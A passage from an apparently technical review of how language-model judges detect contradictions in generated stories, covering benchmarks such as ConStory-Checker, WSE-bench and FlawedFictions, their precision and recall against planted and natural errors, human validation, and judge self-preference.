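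The lower bound assumes that every missing reply listed no errors, and the upper bound assumes that each listed four, the most in any readable reply in this example. A list of errors has no fixed maximum, so the upper bound depends on that assumption. Before the retry, the second range includes Model B's 0.45, so we can't tell which model is better. After the retry, both ranges lie above 0.45, so Model B is better as long as neither of the two missing replies listed more than four errors.

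ConStory-Checker produces five replies per story, one for each category. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of being unreadable, excluding every story with an unreadable reply would discard 41% of the stories, along with many readable replies. It would be better to calculate each category's density from the stories with a readable reply for that category, then add the five densities. Researchers should also report the share of unreadable replies for each writing model, because the comparison between models may be biased if these rates differ.

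### How long a story stays free of contradictions

WSE-bench counts only the first contradiction in each interactive story, so its score doesn't depend on word counts and duplicate records can't inflate it. But some stories stop before the planned 20 steps, usually because a component of the writing system fails. Only four of the 6,048 stories reached a proper ending before then.

Treating an interrupted story as consistent to the end would reward failure, while treating it as contradictory would penalize an error nobody observed. Chen and colleagues instead use a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics for estimating survival when some patients leave a study early. At each step *k*, they count

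- Y, the stories that reach step *k* and had no contradiction before it
- D, the stories among these whose first contradiction occurs at step *k*

The estimated share of stories still free of contradictions after step *t* is the product of (1 − D/Y) over all steps up to *t*. An interrupted story counts in Y only for the steps it completed.

In an invented example with ten stories and five planned steps, three stories stop after step 2, and the last three without a contradiction stop after step 4.

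| Step | Y | D | Calculation | Estimated share without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 × 9/9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.90 × 4/6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 × 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | – | No stories left | Unknown |

Judges found contradictions in four of the ten stories, so by a simple count 60% are consistent. The curve falls to 45% because three of the ten stopped after two steps and provide no evidence about later steps. This estimate assumes that the interrupted stories would have developed contradictions at the same rate as the others. If a system tends to crash when its plot becomes complicated, the curve will probably be too high.

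The final score is the average height of the curve over all planned steps, multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues calculate it in two ways, which differ only in how they treat steps where no stories remain under observation. The main version carries the last value forward, which in the example gives (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 5 × 100 = 66. The stricter version uses zero for those steps, which gives 57.

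The two versions of the score were equal in 119 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of model and writing system. When many stories stopped early, one version could rise while the other fell. Adding a planning component to systems that used Qwen2.5-7B raised the main consistency score by 26.0 points and lowered the stricter one by 64.9. The share of planned steps that the systems completed also fell by 44.7 percentage points. These results provide little evidence that planning made the stories more consistent, and the stricter score mostly reflects the missing steps. Chen and colleagues report the share of completed steps separately, so such cases are easy to recognize.

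Steps without a verdict cause a smaller version of the missing-reply problem. WSE-bench excludes them, so they never count as consistent by default. But if judges disagree most often about steps that contain contradictions, the score will still be too favourable.

Scores from tests of different planned lengths are not comparable. Among the six most capable models, 56.1% of the first contradictions found within 20 steps came after step 10, so a ten-step test would have missed them.

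The same method could work for finished stories if time were measured in words instead of steps, and the contradiction were placed where the later quotation appears. A clean 4,000-word story and a 9,000-word story with an error at word 8,000 would then count equally up to word 4,000. After that, the shorter story would drop out of the calculation, so it wouldn't be penalized for its length or credited for text it doesn't contain.

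## How many planted contradictions judges find

A low error density can mean that a story is consistent or that the judge missed its contradictions. To tell these apart, researchers plant contradictions in stories and count how many the judge reports. Judges find anywhere from almost none to all of them, depending on the judge, the length of the story and how plainly the planted passages conflict.

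### The ConStory-Checker validation

To test ConStory-Checker, Li and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write 200 stories with deliberate inconsistencies. The stories contain 1,000 planted errors, an average of five per story, split evenly across the five categories.

| Category | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 126 | 121 | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.742 |
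| Factual and detail consistency | 148 | 125 | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.718 |
| Narrative and style | 76 | 70 | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.507 |
| Timeline and plot logic | 147 | 120 | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| World-building and setting | 125 | 114 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.702 |
| Total | 622 | 550 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.678 |

The judge missed 450 of the 1,000 errors. It was clearly worst at narrative and style, where it found about a third of the errors. With only 200 errors per category, chance could explain the small differences in recall among the other four.

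The paper doesn't describe what counted as a match between a flag and a planted error, or whether anyone checked that the model had planted all 1,000 errors. A model can fail to plant a contradiction, for example by writing two passages that are compatible. Such failures lower the measured recall, because the judge is counted as missing errors that don't exist.

Human readers rejected about 30% of the planted errors in FlawedFictions, the test set from *Finding Flawed Fictions* by Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, even though these errors had already passed an automatic filter. If readers would also have rejected 300 of the 1,000 errors in the ConStory-Checker test, and all 550 correct flags concerned the other 700, recall would be 550 / 700, or 79%, rather than 55%. The two teams planted errors differently, so the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to somewhere above 79%.

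### The two professional writers

Li and colleagues also paid two professional web novelists to look for errors in the same 200 stories. Each novelist studied the taxonomy, read the stories and recorded the two conflicting quotations, the type of error and a short explanation for each error.

The writers' results differ between the paper's table and its text. In the table, the writers raised an average of 210 flags each, of which 138.5 were correct, for a recall of 0.139 and an F1 of 0.229. The text reports 171 correct finds and an F1 of 0.281.

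The figures in the text may belong to the better of the two writers. A writer who found 171 errors with an F1 of 0.281 would have flagged about 217 passages. To match the averages in the table, the other writer would have found 106 errors with about 203 flags, for an F1 of 0.18, and the two F1 values do average 0.229. The paper doesn't mention this explanation, and the text could instead contain a copying mistake, since 0.281 also appears in the table as the writers' F1 for timeline errors. With either set of figures, the judge found three to four times as many planted errors as a writer did.

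Li and colleagues conclude that automated evaluation is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgment, but the writers' working conditions make that doubtful. The writers received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. The paper doesn't give the length of these stories, but in the main benchmark the same model's stories average 5,424 words. At that length, the 200 stories would total 1.08 million words and take 72 hours to read at 250 words per minute. Either the test stories were much shorter or the writers skimmed them. The comparison shows that the judge finds more contradictions than hurried readers do.

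The writers did best on characterization, finding 24% of the errors, and worst on factual details, finding 7%. The judge did best on factual details. A hurried reader easily forgets an eye colour or the size of an army, while a language model still has the earlier sentence in its input.

### How FlawedFictions plants an error

FlawedFictions starts from human-written stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. A program with several language-model steps alters them. Suppose that, in the original version of the story about Ada, she never learned to swim and rows out to the lighthouse at the end. The program would plant the contradiction as follows:

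1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and the setting, such as that Ada can't swim. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts on a four-point scale, and the program keeps only facts with a rating of 2 or 3. Reversing a trivial fact would leave the later acts unchanged, while reversing a fundamental one would turn the story into nonsense.
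3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact were false. Ada is now a good swimmer from the start, and at the end she swims to the lighthouse.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Ada can't swim in the first act but swims in the third.
5. The program drops stories in which the second or third act stayed the same, and those with more than five changes. It then has GPT-4o confirm that the altered lines introduce a contradiction.
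6. At least three people judge the proposed error, and the story stays in the set if a majority accepts it.

In one published example, a solitary farmer named Eckert "was never known to speak of his own affairs". In the altered text, after he disappears, his neighbours trade theories based on the personal stories he had told them over the years.

Half of the stories in the final set are unaltered, so researchers can measure how often a judge flags a story that has no planted error. The ConStory-Checker test lacked this advantage because every story in it was meant to contain errors.

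### Results from 2025

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of any model, 0.76. Ahuja and colleagues found the same accuracy for nine undergraduates majoring in English, who gave three answers on each of 50 stories. The students were paid five dollars per story, which was estimated to take 15 minutes, plus a bonus if they did well. Because the sample was only 50 stories, the students' true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

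The students had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.64. They flagged fewer stories than Claude, but a larger share of their flags were correct. Their recall was several times that of the two web novelists, which supports the suspicion that the novelists had too little time, although the two groups also read different stories with different errors.

Accuracy can overstate what a judge found, because a model that flags an altered story gets credit even if it points to two harmless passages. The next table therefore shows how often each model located the planted error, using the localization score's standard. It also shows how often each model flagged an unaltered story, calculated from the published precision and recall. The short stories average 731 words and the longer ones 2,703.

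| Model | Errors located, short stories | Errors located, longer stories | Unaltered stories flagged, short | Unaltered stories flagged, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 72% | 46% | 41% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 47% | 56% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 33% | 31% | 64% |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 33% | 21% | 18% | 37% |
| o1, medium effort | 32% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
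| o3-mini, medium effort | 19% | 8% | 12% | 26% |

Every model in the table located fewer errors and flagged more unaltered stories when the stories were longer. The best accuracy on the longer stories was 0.61, for o1, which rarely flagged anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 77% of the altered longer stories but located the planted error in only 33%, so more than half of those flags were based on the wrong passages. Such flags are of no use when a judge has to list contradictions with quotations.

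The two sets differ in more than length. All the longer stories are fairy tales, and the paper's lead author checked two-thirds of their planted errors alone, because reading them was too much work for paid annotators. Comparing stories within the short set gives cleaner evidence about length. For 13 of 14 models, the localization score fell significantly as stories got longer. The correlations were weak, between about −0.1 and −0.2, but they cover only stories of 132 to 1,236 words.

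More reasoning barely helped o1 and o3-mini. On the short stories, o1's accuracy was 0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high effort. For o3-mini, accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63 as its reasoning grew from under 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens per story, but mainly because it flagged more stories, both with and without planted errors. On the longer stories, o3-mini at high effort flagged about 93% of the unaltered stories and located 6% of the planted errors. Extended thinking did help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its accuracy on the short stories from 0.66 to 0.73 and reducing its false alarms.

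Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether the unaltered stories made the task too easy, since the stories are old and the models had probably seen them in training and might recognize the original wording. To check, they replaced the unaltered stories with the fully rewritten versions from step 3, in which the changed fact is consistent throughout. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as before, so recognizing the originals doesn't seem to have helped them much.

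In another variation, GPT-4o took each story with a planted error and added text that explained the contradiction away. Both judges did much worse at telling these stories from the flawed ones. This is the study's closest test of narrated changes, such as Ada painting her door. It suggests that the judges often noticed the difference between two passages but overlooked the explanation. But nobody checked whether GPT-4o's additions resolved the contradictions, so the judges may have been right to flag some of these stories.

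All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current judges can do. Later work still uses them as reference points. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains reasoning models on FlawedFictions, cites 53% accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini.

### Stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer judge, did far better on much longer texts, though the errors were easier to detect. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* used it with modified ConStory-Checker prompts. Each test story contained one inserted pair of statements, either contradictory or consistent. The later statement was always in the final chapters. The earlier one was either just before those chapters, halfway through the text preceding them, or in the opening chapter.

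| Story length in words | Largest average distance between the statements | Contradictions reported in the right category | Consistent pairs reported as the targeted type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 6 |
| 20,000 | 15,300 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 46,800 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 6 |

The judge reported all 120 contradictions in some category, including those whose two halves were about 101,000 words apart. Neither story length nor the distance between the halves made a measurable difference, though a long text alone was an obstacle for the weaker judge in the earlier trial.

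These contradictions were much easier to find than those in FlawedFictions. Both statements were explicit and made sense on their own, so the judge didn't have to infer anything from the plot. Each pair also contained a unique marker that appeared exactly twice in the story, so that a program could search for it in the judge's reply. Such a rare marker could also have helped the judge connect the two passages. According to the paper, the test provides no evidence about subtle contradictions that arise naturally.

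The test also measures whether a judge finds one conspicuous pair, not whether it lists every contradiction in a long story. In a separate trial, the same judge read complete stories from 20 prompts. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but produced only two and a half times as many reports.

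Longer stories could actually have fewer errors per word, but another result makes this unlikely. The final version of the method places a marker before the last few chapters and tells the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The judge still reads the whole story, but it has to list errors from only about 10,000 words. In 100,000-word stories, it reported 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with the marker, compared with 0.9 when it had to list errors from the whole story. The two figures come from different versions of the story-writing system, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an eightfold difference is too large to dismiss.

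The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect even in a short story. A judge read the same 20 stories of 10,000 words twice with the modified prompts. In the first run, the prompt told the judge to report only what came after a marker, but the stories contained no marker. In the second run, the marker put every chapter in scope. The number of reports nearly tripled, and manual checks found almost the same precision. The share of confirmed errors that the judge reported rose from about 38% to about 91%.

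The confirmed errors in this comparison arose naturally, and the percentages are shares of all the confirmed errors that either run found. Errors that both runs missed aren't counted, so the judge's true recall could be well below 91%. The low figure comes from a prompt that made no sense without the marker, and a careful researcher would not use that prompt. Still, both runs returned lists of plausible contradictions, and the first gave no obvious sign that it had missed more than half of the errors.

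### Flags that match no planted error

In the ConStory-Checker test, 72 of the judge's 622 flags matched no planted error and counted as false alarms. Some may have been real, unintentional mistakes by Qwen. In the main benchmark, the judge recorded 0.27 errors per story on ordinary stories by the same model, so without any planting it would have raised roughly 54 flags in 200 stories. The actual number is probably somewhat higher, because the released ConStory-Bench code counts each subtype only once per story, according to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*.

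So an estimated 54 of the 72 unmatched flags could be the kind that the judge raises on any story by this model. This estimate assumes that the test stories resemble the benchmark stories in length and quality. If those 54 flags point to genuine errors, the judge's precision was 604 / 622, or 97%. If they are false alarms, most of what the judge reports about ordinary stories by this model is wrong. The published precision of 0.884 fits both cases because the planted errors far outnumber everything else the judge flagged in these stories. It therefore can't be used to estimate precision on stories with few errors.

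People could settle the question by checking the 72 flags, but the paper doesn't report that anyone did. In FlawedFictions, Ahuja and colleagues had readers check such flags from four models, and a majority of readers accepted 17 of 145 (12%). Long stories by a language model probably contain more real mistakes than the published, human-written stories in that study, so more of the extra flags should be correct.

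The web novelists also raised flags that matched no planted error, on average 71.5 of 210. In the timeline category, more than half of their flags matched none. The novelists may have misread the stories or found real errors that nobody had planted.

Duplicates may also count as false alarms. In the DeepSeek test, the judge reported each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. Because ConStory-Checker's prompts overlap, it could likewise report a planted characterization error as a timeline error. Unless the evaluation recognized such a report as a duplicate, the report lowered the precision for timeline errors, which was the lowest of the five categories.

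Inserting text can create a second error. In the DeepSeek test, the judge wrongly reported 25% of the consistent pairs as the targeted type of contradiction. It reported 79% as an error of some type, mostly a shift in style. Many of those reports may be correct, because a statement inserted into a finished chapter can sound out of place.

### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

FlawedFictions keeps a planted error only if both GPT-4o and a majority of the human readers accept it, so its design excludes some of the hardest cases. Natural contradictions aren't filtered this way, and some that careful readers would notice only on a second reading would have failed the filter.

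Planted errors can also show up in more places than natural ones. The rewriting step may change up to five places, and a judge gets credit for naming any one of them. In one published example, the narrator says of some girls that he "did not see them again", but they turn up in several later scenes. A natural slip, such as a wrong eye colour, may affect only one word. The altered sentences might also differ in style from the rest of the story. In a retelling of the legend of King Arthur, the inserted text mentions Launcelot's "singular pursuit of personal glory", which sounds more like a modern essay than like the old-fashioned prose around it. No experiment has tested whether judges use such clues.

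Some natural errors are easier to find than the planted ones. FlawedFictions avoids trivial facts, so many of its contradictions concern a character's nature or habits and require some interpretation. Language models often make simpler mistakes when they write stories. For example, ConStory-Checker flagged a story in which a character has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17.

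The available comparisons suggest that planted errors are easier to find overall than natural ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 planted contradictions but, even with the better version of the prompt, at most about 91% of the natural ones. The two samples are small and the planted errors were unusually blatant, so the gap would probably be a different size in another test.

A comparison between judges points to a larger gap. When o4-mini judged stories by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it reported 0.54 errors per 10,000 words. If its precision (0.884) and recall (0.55) were the same as on the planted errors, the real density would be 0.54 × 0.884 / 0.55, or about 0.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 6.2 errors per 10,000 words, counted the same way, in stories that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go. The newer model is unlikely to write so much less consistently. Its stories were longer, at about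 9,400 words instead of 3,700, but the score already adjusts for length.

Either o4-mini finds a much smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro raises many false alarms. The difference in prompts may also contribute. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run both judges on the same unaltered stories and give people enough time to check the flags.

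## Agreement with human readers on generated stories

For stories without planted errors, researchers use human readers' labels as the reference. Language model judges do worse against these labels than on planted errors, but the results come from few cases, and the readers also miss errors.

### The 36-story re-check of ConStory-Checker

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* contains the most direct test of ConStory-Checker on ordinary stories. The paper introduces NarraWorld, a memory system for long-form writing, and compares it with other systems on ConStory-Bench. For the human check, the researchers sampled 12 prompts and took the 36 stories that three systems had produced from them. The systems used GPT-5 to write the stories, with a target length of 8,800 words. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of o4-mini.

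Four native English speakers with backgrounds in narrative analysis served as readers. Two of them read each story independently, without knowing which system had produced it or seeing the judge's results. For each of the 19 error subtypes, they recorded whether the story contained an error of that kind and quoted the evidence. A coordinator settled disagreements, also without seeing the judge's results.

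In the table, a flag means the judge found at least one error of a given subtype in a story. Graphiti is a memory system that stores facts as a graph, and "full context" means the writing model received everything written so far.

| Writing system | Errors confirmed by readers | Found by the judge | Missed by the judge | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
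| Full context | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With so few cases, the judge's precision of 50% and recall of 80% are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 84% for precision and from 28% to more than 99% for recall. The recall interval therefore includes the 55% that ConStory-Checker achieved on planted errors.

The precision is harder to reconcile with the earlier result. A judge with a true precision of 0.884, the figure from the planted errors, would get four or fewer of eight flags right less than 1% of the time. The two tests used different judges, so the type of story may not be the only cause of the drop.

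The judge still ranked the systems much as the readers did. The readers' labels give densities of 0.095 errors per 10,000 words for NarraWorld, 0.096 for full context and 0.289 for Graphiti. The judge's flags give 0.185, 0.200 and 0.385, each about 0.1 higher. False alarms that are equally common for every system preserve the differences between systems but shrink the ratios. Graphiti's error density was about three times NarraWorld's according to the readers, but only about twice according to the judge. However, a single flag changes a system's density by about 0.09, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

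The judge's three densities for the 12 prompts match its densities for all 200 stories in the main results to three decimal places. A random sample would be very unlikely to reproduce all three, so the researchers may have copied one set from the other. The counts in the table give roughly the same densities, so the precision and recall may still be correct.

### Why rare errors lower precision

The judge in this test made few mistakes relative to the number of decisions. The 36 stories and 19 subtypes form 684 pairs, and readers confirmed an error in only five of them. Of the other 679, the judge wrongly flagged four, or 0.6%. Half of its flags were still wrong, because there were so few real errors to find.

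Let *π* be the share of pairs with a real error, *r* the judge's recall, and *a* the share of error-free pairs that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*a*)

When *π* falls, the first term shrinks and the second barely changes. The table applies the judge's measured recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 0.6% to 100 stories (1,900 pairs) for different numbers of real errors.

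| Real errors in 100 stories | Found by the judge | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 8 | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 11 | 88% |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 26% |

The first row has five errors per story, as in Li and colleagues' test with planted errors, and the third has the rate that the readers found in the 36 stories. The same judge could therefore have a precision of 98% on one set and 50% on the other, even if it checks both in the same way. Precision measured on planted errors doesn't carry over to ordinary stories, so researchers need to measure the false-alarm rate on stories like the ones they want to judge.

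Precision will also fall as writing models improve. If a new model makes a third as many errors as an old one, a larger share of the same judge's flags on the new model's stories will be wrong. The judge is then least reliable for the most consistent models, which are the most important ones to tell apart in a benchmark.

### WSE-bench

Chen and colleagues validated their judges on interactive stories, where contradictions are more common. On 120 stories, agreement between the judges' majority and the human labels was 85.7% (95% interval 81.3% to 90.1%), and balanced accuracy was 82.0%. Both figures are weighted to represent the 2,447 stories for which no judge answered "uncertain".

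These 2,447 stories are only 40% of the 6,048 in the benchmark. Some of the others contain little or no text because the writing system failed. The rest include stories that at least one judge marked as too ambiguous to decide. People also labelled 14 of the ambiguous stories, but Chen and colleagues excluded these 14 from the accuracy figures.

The paper doesn't report the precision of an "inconsistent" verdict, but one can calculate it from the two accuracy figures by assuming what share of the stories actually contain a contradiction. That share is probably below half, because a majority of the judges found at most 972 of the 2,447 stories (40%) inconsistent.

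| Assumed share of contradictory stories | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 39% |
| 20% | 76% | 62% |
| 30% | 73% | 78% |

Recall is nearly the same in all three rows, but precision doubles. A judge with 85.7% accuracy can therefore be either right or wrong in most of its "inconsistent" verdicts.

A judge and a human count as agreeing when both call a story inconsistent, even if they found different contradictions. The judges may often differ from one another in this way too. In 334 of the 972 stories that a majority of judges called inconsistent (34%), no two judges named the same kind of conflict. The share was almost the same for stories by the Qwen models and by the more capable models.

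Judges who agree on the type of an inconsistency can still disagree about which earlier fact it contradicts. Chen and colleagues tried to locate that fact in the stories where judges agreed on the type, using only four broad locations, such as the description of the starting world or an earlier step. In 287 of 634 cases (45%), the location was ambiguous or the judges were tied. This was most common for conflicts about time (155 of 275) and least common for conflicts about relationships (1 of 40). A relationship usually appears in the description of the starting world, where it is easy to identify, while a timeline often depends on several steps.

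Chen and colleagues also compared judges with humans on each type of inconsistency, but they counted cases where neither marked a type as present as agreement. Almost any judge scores high on this measure for rare types. In the 36-story re-check, for instance, the two readers agreed on 98.4% of the 684 pairs of story and type, mainly because both left the same 666 unmarked.

The written account of the WSE-bench validation does not report how often two human annotators agreed on consistency, so the judges' 85.7% is hard to interpret. The judges are as good as a human annotator if careful readers agree with each other on about 86% of these stories, but clearly worse if readers agree on 97%.

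### False alarms on human-written stories

Published stories written by people give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because authors and editors have usually removed most contradictions. Ahuja and colleagues collected such figures while testing whether language models introduce plot holes. Their detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a verifier, and they used it on two kinds of generated text:

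- **Summaries.** Models condensed 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each. The detector flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the model with the lowest rate.
- **Modern retellings.** Models moved 207 classic stories to the present day and kept the themes, characters and central conflict. The detector flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o mini.

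Ahuja and colleagues conclude that generated summaries have over 50% more plot holes than the originals, and that retellings have over 100% more. The differences are too large to be chance, but the percentages are hard to interpret because most of the flagged originals probably had no plot hole. When people checked flags that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised on unaltered stories, they accepted only 22%.

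For the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, there are at least three possibilities:

- The false-alarm rate is the same for originals and retellings. Nearly all of the additional flags are then real errors. Since the originals have hardly any, the true increase is much larger than 100%.
- People would accept the same share of flags on both kinds of story. Real errors then rise in step with the flags, and the increase is about 100%, as the paper concludes.
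- The retellings provoke more false alarms. Some or all of the increase then comes from the detector.

Counting how many flags on generated stories people accept would distinguish these cases, but Ahuja and colleagues give only examples. Two of them show how much depends on the reader. In one fairy tale, a dragon sleeps for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. The summary leaves out the waking. Ahuja and colleagues call this a clear contradiction, but many readers would assume the dragon woke up. In a modern retelling, a horse talks to its owner and nobody reacts. That is strange in a realistic setting, but no sentence in the story contradicts it.

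The difference in length makes the result for summaries more convincing. The same detector flagged about 15% of the benchmark's short unaltered stories and 31% of those about four times as long. Summaries are shorter than their originals, so they should produce fewer false alarms, yet the detector flagged them more often. Summaries therefore probably do contain more inconsistencies than their originals, though the size of the increase is unknown.

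If 14% of original stories averaging about 730 words have a flag, the detector raises about 1.9 flags per 10,000 words of human-written fiction. Most published ConStory-Bench error densities are lower than that, and GPT-5's is 0.113. ConStory-Checker uses a different model and prompts, so its false-alarm rate may be far lower. Running it on published fiction would be an easy way to find out how much of a score of 0.113 or 0.5 comes from false alarms.

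### Checking the judge's flags instead of rereading the story

People can also check the judge's results, which takes less time than reading for errors from scratch. For *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, experts reviewed Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for 100 interactive games based on films and narrated by GPT-4o mini. The judge had reported a fact conflict in 64 games, and the experts disputed four of those reports, so its precision for fact conflicts was about 94%.

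This rate is much higher than the 50% in the 36-story re-check, partly because real conflicts were more common here. The player was another model that tried to break the story, and each game continued until the judge confirmed a conflict or 100 turns had passed. The experts were also responding to the judge's findings, and someone given a specific complaint with an explanation may be more likely to see a conflict than someone who only reads the story.

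In a repeat of the test, two other judges reported fact conflicts in 60% and 67% of games. Similar totals don't show that the judges flagged the same problems. Two judges that flag 60 and 64 of the same 100 stories might have as few as 24 flagged stories in common.

A small trial with a human narrator provides better evidence about false alarms. One of the paper's authors narrated the game based on *Iron Man* twice, once for 19 turns and once for 100, and the judge flagged no conflict in either session. However, a judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of consistent responses would still pass 119 in a row about 5% of the time, and it would end about 40% of flawless games within 20 turns. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a serious problem with false alarms. The narrator also knew the benchmark's rules, and the trial covered only one film.

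### What agreement with readers can prove

Human readers are an imperfect reference because they overlook errors. The English students in Ahuja and colleagues' study found 64% of the planted errors in stories of about 700 words, and the novelists in the ConStory-Checker test, who were working in a hurry, found about 14%. Readers of a 9,000-word story probably miss more than the students did, even when they take their time.

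The 36-story re-check gives an estimate of the number of natural errors. One reader marked 12 story–subtype pairs, the other marked 13, and they had seven in common. These counts are pooled, since four people shared the reading. If every marked error is real and the two readers noticed errors independently, each found a little over half of them. The estimated total is 12 × 13 / 7, or about 22, of which 18 were marked by at least one reader. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It tends to underestimate the total when some errors are harder to notice than others.

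However, the final reference list contained only five errors, so the coordinator must have rejected most of the pairs that only one reader had marked and at least two that both had marked. The paper describes the coordinator's task as settling disagreements, but doesn't explain why the coordinator rejected pairs that both readers had marked.

The judge's results depend heavily on that decision. If all 18 marked pairs were used as the reference, its recall would be between 22% and 44% instead of 80%. Its precision would be between 50% and 100%, because any or all of its four false alarms might be among the pairs that the coordinator rejected.

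Missed errors affect precision and recall differently. Suppose the judge flags Ada's swim to the lighthouse, but both readers have forgotten the remark that she never learned to swim. The test counts a correct flag as a false alarm. If readers find a share *h* of the real errors, regardless of whether the judge finds them, and never mark a false one, then

measured precision = true precision × *h*

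Blind reading tends to understate precision. At the students' rate of 64%, a measured precision of 50% would mean a true precision of 78%.

Measured recall is more likely to be too high than too low, because it covers only the errors that people noticed, which are probably the easier ones. When the judge and the readers both overlook a contradiction, the test counts it as agreement that the story is consistent. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* contains a possible example. In a case study of a NarraWorld story, the researchers noticed that the cover of a sketchbook changes from green to blue. The readers confirmed only one error in the 12 NarraWorld stories they checked, but the paper doesn't say whether this story was among them.

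A human reader is a fairer standard for the judge than a perfect list. The two readers' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55. Their positive agreement, which ignores the pairs that neither marked, was 2 × 7 / (2 × 7 + 5 + 6) = 56%. Between the judge and the final list, it was 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 4 + 1) = 62%. By this measure, the judge matched the final list about as well as the readers matched each other. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the coordinator had already removed the most disputed labels from the list.

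A judge can also agree with readers without searching for contradictions. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* compared readers' and the judge's ratings of 15 stories of at least 40,000 words, scored for their world and coherence on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge's ratings differed from the readers' by 5.1 points on average, while two readers differed from each other by 5.5. But the judge rated each chapter separately and then the whole story from a summary, so it never compared the full text of any two chapters. Its agreement with readers is therefore no evidence that it would notice a contradiction between chapters.

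In a better test, people would first search the stories without seeing the judge's results, then check every flag from the judge and from the other readers against the text. The first step would find errors that the judge missed, and the second would keep its correct flags from being counted as false alarms. Everyone would still miss some real errors, so the measured recall would remain an upper estimate. The test would also need many more than 36 stories. At the rate found in the re-check, collecting 100 confirmed errors would take about 720 stories, or more than six million words for each reader.

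## Whether judges favour stories by their own model

A judge that misses half of all contradictions can still rank writing models correctly, as long as it misses about the same share for each of them. The ranking becomes unreliable if the judge overlooks more errors in stories by its own model, or by other models from the same company. Researchers call this self-preference and have found it in several tasks, but they disagree about how much of it depends on who wrote the text.

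### Separating favour from quality

A judge may rate its own model's text highly because the text is good rather than because the judge is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to distinguish these two explanations. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but in many of those cases their answers were better.

For a judge that looks for errors, the solution is to count only errors that exist. Let *m*(J, W) be the share of real errors in writer W's text that judge J misses, which is 1 minus recall. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference with a ratio:

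self-preference ratio = *m*(J, J) / average of *m*(J, W) over all unrelated writers W

The average leaves out models from the judge's own family, such as other sizes of the same model. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge misses twice as large a share of errors in its own text as in the other models' text. Writing more consistent stories doesn't raise the ratio by itself, because the ratio measures only the share of errors missed.

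The more errors a judge misses in general, the lower the ratio's upper limit. ConStory-Checker missed 45% of planted errors. If it missed the same share in stories by unrelated writers, its ratio couldn't exceed 2.2, while the ratio for a judge that missed only 2% could reach 50. The ratio also doesn't count false alarms, and a judge could favour its own model by raising fewer of them.

### How unequal recall changes a ranking

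Suppose two models each write a contradiction into half of their stories. The judge's recall, the share of contradictory stories that it flags, is 50% for stories by its own model and 60% for stories by the other. Its specificity, the share of consistent stories that it leaves unflagged, is 95% for both.

| | Judge's own model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with a contradiction | 50% | 50% |
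| Correctly flagged | 0.5 × 0.50 = 25% | 0.5 × 0.60 = 30% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% |
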